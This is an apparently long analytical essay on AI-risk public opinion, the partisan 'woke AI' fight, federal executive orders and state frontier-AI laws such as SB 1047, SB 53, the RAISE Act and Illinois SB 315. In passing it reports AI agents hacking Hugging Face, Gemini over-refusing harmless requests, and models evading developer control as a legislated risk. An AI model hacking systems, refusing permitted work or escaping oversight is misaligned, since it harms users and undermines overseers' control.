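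In its funding proposal on the fundraising site Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab planned to measure both stated intentions and real actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign. The group's recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, which, according to Waging Nonviolence, has put over a third of its 2026 grants into campaigns about AI and data centers. The environmental result may still be right, but it would be useful for someone with no stake in climate campaigning to replicate it.

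Jobs came first in the American test but well down the list in the British one. The country, the method or the exact wording could explain the difference. Extinction did badly in both, but that may be because it is abstract. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a study in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was a hypothetical about the future, while the others came from real news reports. This suggests that a catastrophic theme can compete when the story has an identifiable victim.

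There is also reason not to rely too heavily on what people say would move them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg and Tappin, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI chatbots tried to change participants' opinions or get them to act, for example by signing real petitions or donating to charity. The chatbots raised petition signing by as much as 19.7 percentage points, but there was no sign that persuasion that worked well on attitudes also worked well on behavior. The experiments tested persuasive chatbots rather than short messages, so they don't refute either message test, but they do make a ranking based on stated intentions look less reliable.

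### Starting with present harms

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with the harms people already care about and use public concern about them to win rules that also work against catastrophic ones. Their main example is suicides linked to chatbots. Angry parents might demand safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also leave a government better equipped to deal with a model that helps make pathogens. This is a version of Kasirzadeh's coalition argument, with data on which harms to put first.

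Trippenbach and colleagues argue, partly from Google search data, that concern about chatbot harms could spread into support for broader AI regulation. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023, then rose in late August 2025 after news about a teenager's suicide. The timing suggests a link, but some people who searched may have wanted only parental controls. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that a campaign could get no further than age limits for chatbots, or could provoke opponents to portray the whole subject as a moral panic. They consider broader support possible, depending on what campaigners and politicians do next.

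The research firm Engagious tried out a script with this structure. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about what they are hearing. The script started with jobs, data centers, harm to children and privacy, and only later turned to catastrophe. It ended with six policies:

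- government tests of AI systems
- mandatory incident reports
- a "kill switch"
- tighter export controls on chips
- freedom for states to pass AI laws
- more local control over data centers

In the first round, participants supported all six policies, including tests and kill switches, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. This is encouraging for a broad coalition. But warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did not persuade conservatives that catastrophe was plausible, although liberals found them fairly convincing.

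For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. The firm reports that catastrophic risks then stopped sounding like fearmongering. Engagious had expected present harms to make warnings about future ones more credible, but hadn't foreseen that people would also need a real example.

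This counts somewhat against the idea that everyday harms naturally lead people to bigger ones. The first script had those harms in the same place, and conservatives still weren't convinced. But between rounds Engagious also dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, added one about dehumanization, and acknowledged that the subject sounded like science fiction. It always put present harms first, so nobody knows how the Hugging Face story would have done as an opening. Focus groups can show why an argument fails, but not how many voters would respond the same way.

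Conservatives grudgingly accepted government action after hearing the script, but they were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" as a concept. They might therefore be less suspicious of a proposal that specifies exactly what a safety office would do than of one that seeks approval for AI safety in general. The six policies didn't include rules on offensive images, so the sessions don't show how conservatives would have reacted to a list that did.

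### Concern about losing control

The most encouraging figures for work on catastrophic harms come from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that polls voters about AI. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely US voters through online panels on June 10 and 11 and asked them to choose between mandatory safety standards for the most advanced models and no regulation. The description of the standards mentioned stopping AI from being used to make bioweapons or from evading human control, but did not mention offensive output. Voters preferred the standards by 78% to 8%, with 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans in favor.

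The parties were similarly close on most other items. Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of export controls (72% to 61%) and national-security testing (65% to 56%), while Democrats were slightly more supportive of government-led standards and coordinating with allies. The poll had only about 339 Republicans, so small gaps could easily be due to chance. AIPI reports a margin of error of 4.2 points for the whole sample. If the same weighting affects each party's figures, and there were about as many Democrats as Republicans, chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of at least eight to ten points. Only the 11-point gap on export controls is clearly above that range.

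These figures are weaker evidence against adding popular issues to a catastrophic-risk bill than they first appear. The 78% is close to the 80% support that the imaginary bill started with, but the alternative in the survey was unattractive because it left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. When AIPI simply asked people whether they supported or opposed each policy, 65% supported a formal review before release and 59% supported national-security testing.

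People may not hold these opinions strongly. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. A bill with 78% support in a poll can still fail because hardly anyone will change their vote over it. Adding child protection might help by making existing supporters care more, even if their number barely changes.

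AIPI also found that 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. Yet according to a figure credited to the Seismic Foundation, concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The figure is supposed to come from the survey behind the foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which covered more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. Such a large fall by 2025 is hard to reconcile with 84% wanting Congress to act a year later.

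The reported fall in concern about loss of control, to 36%, may not have happened. The 36% comes from a survey in June 2025, so the higher figure must come from an earlier poll, which may have used a different question or different countries. Trippenbach and colleagues, who draw heavily on the same survey, say that concern was holding steady at around 60% in various polls, which is hard to reconcile with a drop to 36% unless the questions differed.

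AIPI's question also makes agreement easy. It combines a claim about danger with one about what Congress should do, and someone who accepts only the second may still say yes. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements, especially on subjects they haven't thought much about. People can also want a precaution without being very worried, as when they buy a smoke alarm.

Finally, the polls were taken a year apart and covered different groups, likely US voters and adults in five countries. AI can change a lot in a year. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic restricted the release of a model because it was so good at finding flaws in widely used software. Some of the difference could be a real increase in concern, but measuring that would require asking similar samples the same question in both years.

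One set of AIPI's questions comes fairly close to testing a bundle. Respondents preferred banning local data centers to allowing them without AI-specific rules by 57% to 21%. When the data centers came with guardrails, including protection against extreme risks, security standards, transparency and retraining for workers, respondents preferred allowing them by 47% to 38%. The package made data centers more acceptable, but the poll can't show which parts raised support. It might have been the retraining, with protection against extreme risks adding nothing.

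### An experiment on the label itself

No published experiment appears to vary what the "AI safety" label covers. Campaigners could have tested this with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which covers both superintelligence and protecting children. In its polling, 77% of people agreed that companies must not exploit children through AI that creates emotional attachment. But the published figures are for separate statements, so they show that the individual positions are popular, not how grouping them affects support.

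A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could write a short proposal requiring companies to test their most powerful models for the ability to help make biological weapons, with a federal office checking the results. They would randomly assign people to read one of five versions.

| Version | Rules added to the bioweapons tests | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | AI safety |
| Children, shared name | Chatbots must not encourage children to harm themselves | AI safety |
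| Offensive output, shared name | Image generators must refuse to mock religious or racial groups | AI safety |
| Children, separate names | The same rule for chatbots and children | Catastrophic risk; child protection |
| Offensive output, separate names | The same rule for image generators | Catastrophic risk; content policy |

After reading, everyone would say whether they supported the whole proposal, whether they would support the bioweapons tests in a separate vote, and whether the federal office deserved its budget and authority. The last two questions are essential because someone who hates the image rule will naturally oppose a package that contains it, and spillover occurs only if that person also turns against the bioweapons tests or the office. To check that people mean their answers, the researchers could offer to send each person's view to their representative.

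Comparing the first three versions would show whether adding an issue raises or lowers support. If support for the bioweapons tests fell with the image rule but not with the child rule, the problem would be contested content rules rather than breadth. Researchers would measure the effect of the name by comparing versions with identical rules but different names. If the image rule reduced support equally under both names, campaigners focused on catastrophic risks would do better to keep it out of their bills than to rename the field.

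The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the bioweapons tests have 65% support alone and 60% with the image rule. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), and accept a 5% chance of seeing one that isn't there (5% significance). With support of *p*₁ and *p*₂ in the two groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

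The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For 65% and 60%, the brackets contain 0.2275 + 0.24 = 0.4675, and the squared difference is 0.0025. This gives about 1,470 people per group, or about 4,400 for the first three versions and 7,350 for all five. If the researchers compared the first three versions with each other and corrected for three comparisons, they would need about 1,960 per group.

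An ordinary poll is too small to reliably detect a modest effect of the label. If AIPI had split its 1,007 respondents into two equal groups, it could have reliably detected only a difference of about 8.5 points or more, and weighting raises that threshold. Judging by its margin of error, AIPI's weighted sample is about as precise as a simple random sample of 540 people. A similar panel would therefore need about 2,700 people per group, rather than the 1,470 that would be enough with simple random sampling.

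Averages could also hide the partisan split that people fear. For example, the image rule might cut Republican support for the bioweapons tests from 65% to 55% and leave Democratic support unchanged. To detect a ten-point difference between the parties' reactions, researchers would need about 730 people from each party in each version. Groups of 1,470 would be just about large enough if every participant identified with one of the two parties. Detecting a five-point difference would take four times as many people.

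Even a large experiment would measure only people's reactions to a few sentences they had just read. Voters would also hear politicians and commentators argue about the proposal for months. The researchers could imitate some of this by telling half the people who read each version that a leader of their own party had attacked the proposal as censorship. The attack might turn some people against the bioweapons tests even when the proposal contained no rule about images.

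## Whether the fight over "woke AI" reached catastrophic-risk work

In early 2024, some people who worried about AI catastrophes feared that conservatives would see "AI safety" as another name for "woke AI" and turn against all AI safety work. Much since then seems to support that prediction. Donald Trump returned to the presidency, revoked Joe Biden's AI order on his first day, and later told federal agencies not to buy "woke" models. But the prediction is right only if anger about content rules also damaged work on catastrophes. Many Republicans already had another reason to oppose that work, since they dislike regulating industry.

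### Safety as censorship

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, accused AI's critics of censorship in June 2023, eight months before the Gemini pictures. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) dismisses first the fear of extinction and then the fear of harmful output, for different reasons.

He calls the idea that AI will cause extinction a category error, arguing that AI is code that people own and control and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He complains that believers offer no testable hypothesis, and he compares them to an apocalyptic cult. None of these objections involves speech. On harmful output, he argues from the history of social media, where he thinks systems for removing the worst posts led officials and activists to demand ever more removals. He accepts a few limits, such as those on child pornography and incitement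 to violence, but tells readers not to let the "thought police" suppress AI.

Andreessen knew about the dispute over names. He described "AI safety" as the term used by people who feared that AI would kill everyone, and "AI alignment" as the term used by people who worried about offensive output, a division few researchers would recognize. He added that the first group was frustrated and wanted to rename its subject "AI notkilleveryoneism", which he found clear but not yet popular. He could tell the two causes apart and rejected both, so a separate name would not have won him over.

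Andreessen does sometimes lump the two groups together. The essay describes AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers as a single profession whose members are paid to be doomers. In October 2023 he published a manifesto with a list of enemies, which Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes. The list includes "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", sustainability and ESG, the environmental, social and governance standards that some investors apply to companies. He objects that all of these hold technology back, which is a much broader complaint than one about chatbots refusing to draw certain images.

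The writer Alan Jacobs replied, in notes on a copy of the June essay, that the people who worry about AI are not the ones who want speech codes on social media. His example was Yudkowsky, who "ain't exactly woke".

A later newsletter article, The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence*, comes much closer to the confusion people feared. The writer recalls that Anthropic's founders said they were guarding against runaway AI, and complains that users instead get a content filter with a progressive slant. The writer argues that the safety movement is building tools for censorship, and that the "doomers" who want to stop AI altogether give it cover by making rules on what AI may say look moderate by comparison. The writer admits that some people in the field sincerely fear superintelligence, but calls that scenario largely a distraction.

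This is the kind of association Yitz described in 2022. The label contributes to it, since the writer complains that "safety" sounds too reasonable for anyone to oppose. The article might have been harder to write if work on catastrophes had a separate name. But much of its argument depends on one company both warning about catastrophe and refusing requests, and Anthropic would still do both under any name.

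### The Gemini pictures

Gordon (2023), in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, pointed out that Andreessen's 2023 essay cited no particular case of AI censorship going too far. Google's Gemini image generator became such a case in February 2024. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests entirely.

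*Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people after critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke". The critics were attacking a contested content rule, and nothing in the episode concerned weapons or loss of control. Government work on those two risks suffered no immediate damage. The US AI Safety Institute carried on, and NIST still covered weapons information in its July guide to generative AI.

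Musk, like Solana, doesn't fit the spillover theory well. In 2023 he complained that companies were training AI to be woke, but he has kept warning that AI could kill people. During his 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, he told the jury that in the worst case AI could kill everyone, and the judge ordered him to drop the subject (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*).

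### The revocation of Executive Order 14110

The Gemini pictures also came too late to explain Trump's promise to repeal Biden's order. He made it at a rally in late 2023, where he also pledged to ban the use of AI to censor Americans (Defense One, 2024). The 2024 Republican platform repeated the promise on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. It called instead for AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing."

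The second complaint probably wasn't about the order's safety section, which had no rule on offensive output. The order also covered privacy, algorithmic discrimination and disruption to labor, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies. By July 2024 the order had led to a rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programs, which is a likelier target for someone looking for left-wing ideas.

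Trump revoked Biden's whole AI order on January 20, 2025, and signed a replacement three days later (GovCIO, 2025). The revocation ended the requirement for developers to report their bioweapons tests. In the new order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

That was a loss for work on catastrophes, and none of the stated reasons for it concerned bioweapons. It happened because Biden had put the reporting requirement in the same order as his equity policies. This supports putting such requirements in separate laws, but not giving them separate names, since calling this one "catastrophic risk reporting" would not have saved it when the entire order was repealed. A separate order might not have survived either, because the requirement also burdened companies, and the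 platform's objections covered burdens as well as ideology.

Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute instead blamed the way Biden issued the order. In a statement quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*, he said Biden had politicized the issue by claiming so much authority in a 110-page order without working with Congress, where bipartisan support for a law had been growing. If Thierer is right, an order confined to bioweapons could have been revoked too. His account also fits the dates better than one that starts with Google's pictures.

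### Vance in Paris

In February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the title of the earlier meeting at Bletchley Park. He mocked image generators that had shown George Washington as Black and promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias. He also warned that when big established companies ask for safety regulation, they may be seeking their own benefit rather than the public's.

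Vance's speech is the best official evidence that the word "safety" had become a liability. He explicitly rejected the word in front of foreign leaders and attacked content rules in the same speech. The Commerce Department dropped the word from its institute's title a few months later. But Vance contrasted safety with opportunity and treated ideological bias as a separate point. His suspicion of companies that ask for regulation also did not depend on the controversies over image generators.

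The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's closing statement. Their refusal is weak evidence of how they viewed catastrophic risk, because the statement was mainly about making AI inclusive and sustainable.

### The "woke AI" order

That July, Trump attacked content rules directly. He said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models as he announced an order on AI that the government buys (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most destructive ideologies that developers can build into a model. Its first example is the altered Founding Fathers in Google's AI images.

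The order allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, and it must be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless a user asks for them or can readily see them. Sellers can satisfy part of the second principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model. If an agency cancels a contract because the seller broke the rules and failed to fix the problem, the seller pays for removing the model. Trump allowed exceptions for national security systems and added that the government should hesitate to regulate what models do in the private market.

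A model could follow both principles and still refuse the pathogen request. The order doesn't contain the word "safety", and its only references to catastrophe are rhetorical. One of its examples is a model's answer that a user should not misgender somebody even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, and the order also calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI".

On the same day, the administration released its AI action plan, which called for NIST to remove references to DEI and misinformation from its risk framework. The plan also called for research on controlling AI systems and for testing the most advanced models for national security risks, including help with biological weapons. In effect, the administration separated the two kinds of harm, keeping part of the work on catastrophic risks and dropping the contested content rules. If "safety" had simply come to mean "woke", the administration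 would probably have dropped both.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the word "woke" did come up in a dispute over dangerous uses of AI. Anthropic would not let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In February, Trump called Anthropic a radical left, woke company and told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk.

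Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons is fairly close to the concerns of people who fear losing control of AI, and neither of its two restrictions was a rule about offensive output. "Woke", an insult from the fight over content, was now being applied to a limit on the use of force. The insult probably didn't cause the dispute, though. The Pentagon objected to a supplier telling it what it could do, and would presumably have objected whatever Anthropic called the restrictions.

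The damage was also fairly specific to Anthropic. By May, according to the Center for AI Safety, the Pentagon had agreements for "lawful operational use" with eight AI companies, but not with Anthropic. Yet Anthropic was still taking part in the Commerce Department's voluntary program for testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities, even as the president was calling the company woke. The program was also growing, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's company xAI had just joined it.

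### Conservatives who took up AI risk

Opposition to the AI industry was meanwhile growing inside Trump's movement. In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation through Trump's main budget bill. Woolf describes how it failed in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was among the first to call for its removal. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other governors wrote to congressional leaders to defend the powers of the states. Two senators negotiated a five-year version, but the deal collapsed after Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and others protested to the office of one of the senators. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

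Fewer senators were worried about AI than that vote suggests, since some gave up on the moratorium only when they saw it was going to lose. The moratorium would have blocked laws on many AI problems, not just catastrophic ones, and its conservative opponents had different motives. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted to keep a law that protected children. Others defended states' rights, disliked the power of technology companies, or worried about jobs. Some evangelical Christians objected to the attempt to build something greater than the human mind, which Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, called "blasphemous".

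Some of these people later supported measures against catastrophes. In September 2025, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to have the government test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. The next month, Bannon signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

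Conservatives also supported some limits on content. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, passed with wide support from both parties and an endorsement from Melania Trump. An advocate for AI safeguards told Woolf that he hoped to build on that success. Conservatives like Paxton got involved in AI policy partly to protect children. So the 2024 prediction was too sweeping about content as well as catastrophes. Conservatives objected to rules that seemed to favor the other side's values, but they often welcomed rules against sexual abuse and harm to children.

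### The order of June 2026

The White House moved closer to these conservatives in the spring of 2026. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding ways to break into computer systems, officials began to consider an order on government oversight of advanced AI. The Center for AI Safety cites a *New York Times* report that Mythos was the reason for the change. More than 60 of Trump's allies signed a letter urging the government to vet all AI models before release. After meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing that May, Trump said they had talked about possibly working together on guardrails.

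Trump abruptly postponed signing the first draft of an AI executive order in late May, then issued a nearly identical order on June 2 (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Cameron called the order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach (*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026).

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the National Security Agency use a classified set of tests to decide which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The administration later finalized the details,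 according to an official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

Like the order on woke AI, this one doesn't contain the word "safety". It is also much narrower than Biden's order, since it covers hacking but has no provisions on biological weapons or loss of control, and it relies on cooperation where Biden's required reports. With this order, the president restored some of what supporters of work on catastrophic risks had lost under him in January 2025, but he required little of companies.

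### The backlash of autumn 2026

Three months later, a warning about catastrophe set off the most hostile campaign against AI safety. On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on Twitter that he had resigned from Anthropic, in a thread that got more than 173 million views. Weeks of news coverage about AI risk followed, and the heads of several AI companies endorsed finding ways to pace development of the most advanced models. Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". The White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism".

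For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts promoting the criticism. He sorted them into nine lines of attack, including claims that AI safety was connected to the "woke left", that effective altruism was a "doomer cult", and that existing liability laws made regulation unnecessary. Another was criticism of the testing organization METR. All nine had been around for some time and became much more common right after Coxon's resignation.

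Johnston is sympathetic to AI safety and looked for accounts that attacked it, so his collection can't show how common these opinions were among conservatives. It is better evidence of what the critics said and when. The timing can be explained without a new scandal about a chatbot's politics. The table covers whether the main charges depend on content rules. Two of these charges also appeared in the *Washington Examiner*, a conservative news outlet.

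| Charge | What critics claim | Does it depend on content rules? | Would a separate name have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearmongering | AI is not going to take over the world | No | No, because critics reject the prediction itself |
| "Doomer cult" | Effective altruists are extremists | No | No, because critics already use a separate name |
| Regulatory capture | Leading companies want rules that hurt their rivals | No | No |
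| Paid influence | Wealthy donors and companies are behind the warnings | No | No |
| No need for regulation | Existing liability laws are enough | No | No |
| "Woke left" | AI safety serves a left-wing agenda | Possibly | Perhaps in part |

In *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, Hallas (2026) reported in mid-September that Trump had largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering, which put him at odds with industry leaders and Congress. In *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (2026), Hallas reported that critics alleged regulatory capture, warning that the safety push was meant to sideline companies that favor open-source models.

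Andreessen had made the same charge in 2023, using a comparison with Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they sincerely thought drinking was destroying society, and bootleggers supported it because it removed their legal competition. In AI, he thought, the Baptists were the people who feared extinction, and the bootleggers, whom he expected to win, were chief executives who wanted the government to protect them from new competitors.

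This charge is persuasive because companies like Anthropic and OpenAI are asking for rules that they would help to shape. Separating catastrophic risk from content harms wouldn't change that, and might make the charge more persuasive, because a narrower movement would have fewer kinds of supporters. Critics could more easily portray it as a few companies and their donors than they could a campaign that includes bereaved parents and Southern Baptists.

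A separate name for catastrophic-risk work could plausibly weaken only the "woke left" charge. Even then, critics can call somebody left-wing without citing a content rule, by pointing to an organization's donors or a former job in the Biden administration. The White House complained about effective altruism, a name that has nothing to do with chatbot refusals. People outside the movement mostly associate that name with the movement's ideas and money.

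### Competing explanations

Four things could explain conservative attacks on AI safety: spillover from fights about content, opposition to regulation, industry money, and elite cues (signals from party leaders or other trusted figures about which side to take).

Opposition to regulation explains the record best. It explains why Trump ended mandatory reporting but accepted voluntary tests, and why the order of June 2026 rules out licensing. It also explains why Andreessen could reject both the catastrophic-risk and content sides of AI safety for different reasons and arrive at the same policy. It explains the "woke AI" order less well, because there the government used its buying power to influence what models say, and it can't explain Hawley's position.

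Industry money probably made the attacks louder. In August 2025, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and others pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. Johnston found that many of the accounts behind the backlash had ties to the industry, its political groups or the White House, although some prominent critics had no known ties. But Trump promised to repeal Biden's order long before these super PACs existed, and the industry lost the fight over the moratorium. Companies and investors whose real objection was to the cost of regulation may also have used the "woke" label because conservatives already liked that argument. If so, money and spillover both contributed to the attacks.

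Cues from political elites could matter a lot because most people know little about AI policy. Allen told Woolf that people look to politicians for signals about what to think, and that Trump's praise for the technology industry competed with warnings from senators such as Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn. The signals to Republicans have been unusually mixed. Within five months, Trump had talked about guardrails with Xi, signed an order on testing advanced models, and called the fear of AI a hoax, while Bannon and Hawley opposed him for much of that time. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing factions rather than two sides. That may have kept AI from dividing voters as neatly as climate change has.

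Spillover has the least direct support of the four. Critics did apply the word "woke" to people who work on catastrophic risks, in the Dossier article, in Trump's attack on Anthropic, and in one of Johnston's nine lines of attack. But in the last two cases, the critics had other reasons that were strong enough on their own. Public statements can't rule out that a Republican legislator who might have defended the bioweapons tests found it easier to let them go because the order containing them looked left-wing.

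Polls taken before and after Trump's "hoax" post could help separate these explanations. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, which found strong Republican support for mandatory safety standards, could serve as a baseline. If support stayed as high after the post, neither his signal nor the charge of wokeness had moved many voters. If it fell, researchers would still need to determine which was responsible, because Republicans were by then hearing both.

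## Narrow and broad AI laws compared

If bundling these harms reduces support, laws limited to catastrophes should pass more easily and last longer than laws that also cover discrimination or offensive output. American states have passed narrow catastrophe laws and a more contested discrimination law since 2024, which allows a rough test. The test is rough mainly because legislators have seldom put both kinds of harm in one bill, so most of the comparison is between laws on different subjects.

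### California's two attempts

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, was about as narrow as a safety bill could be. It required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harm". The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), lists four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
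- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The bill's definition excluded harm from information that ordinary people could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill could not have required an image generator to refuse a request for a cartoon.

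The state Senate passed the bill by 32–1 in May and the Assembly by 48–16 in August, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Senate then accepted the Assembly's changes by 30–9. Opposition had grown by then, although the bill contained no content rules. OpenAI and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi had both come out against it.

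Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He noted that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. Some of those concerned deepfakes, so he accepted rules on content in the same month that he rejected the narrow bill on catastrophes.

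Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the bill much narrower than SB 1047. It was narrower mostly in what it required of companies, and it covered nearly the same harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

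SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire outside auditors every year. SB 53 instead requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, without telling them what standards to meet, and to report serious incidents. In further concessions to opponents, legislators dropped audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and exempted companies with revenues below $500 million from the stricter rules.

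Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. The final Senate vote was 29–8, as California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) records, almost the same as the 30–9 for SB 1047. (The Senate had also passed SB 53 unanimously earlier in the year, but California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) shows that the Assembly added the safety-framework rules afterward.)

This is the cleanest comparison because the author, the state, the governor and the list of harms all stayed much the same. Legislators' support also barely changed. Governor Newsom changed his mind, but his complaint that the earlier bill covered only the largest models can't have been decisive, because SB 53 has the same limit. The lighter requirements are a better explanation. A working group Newsom had convened also recommended this approach, and Anthropic supported the bill, both of which helped.

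### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act passed both houses by wide margins in June 2025. Its original version covered incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it to be closer to California's law.

Although the bill was narrow, a super PAC funded by the AI industry made Assemblyman Alex Bores, who wrote it, its first target when he ran for Congress. The group's spokesman told Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that Bores was a tool of the effective altruism movement. Bores replied that the industry saw him as an obstacle to its control "over the American worker, over our kids, over the environment". He was defending a narrow law by appealing to a broad set of concerns, much as the bereaved parents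 did when they wrote to Hochul in support of it.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, becoming the first state to require outside audits of the largest developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to California's and New York's. California had dropped the audit requirement to placate opponents, but the Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110–0 and the Senate by 52–5, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Illinois SB 315 Heads to Governor*.

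A catastrophic-risk law can therefore be fairly demanding and still pass almost unanimously. Illinois had the advantage of going third, when California already required large developers to publish safety plans and New York soon would. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) treats the three laws as essentially a national framework, so each new state adds less to a company's costs than the first did.

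The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* counts nine similar bills elsewhere. Democrats proposed four, Republicans proposed four, and members of both parties proposed one together.

### Colorado's discrimination law

In May 2024, Colorado took on a more divisive subject with SB 24-205, which covered software that helps make important decisions, such as who gets a mortgage, a university place or a job. The law required developers and the businesses using their software to disclose, report and take steps to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". It did not address bioweapons or offensive cartoons. All nine of its sponsors were Democrats, and it passed the House by 41–22 and the Senate by 28–7, according to LegiScan's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

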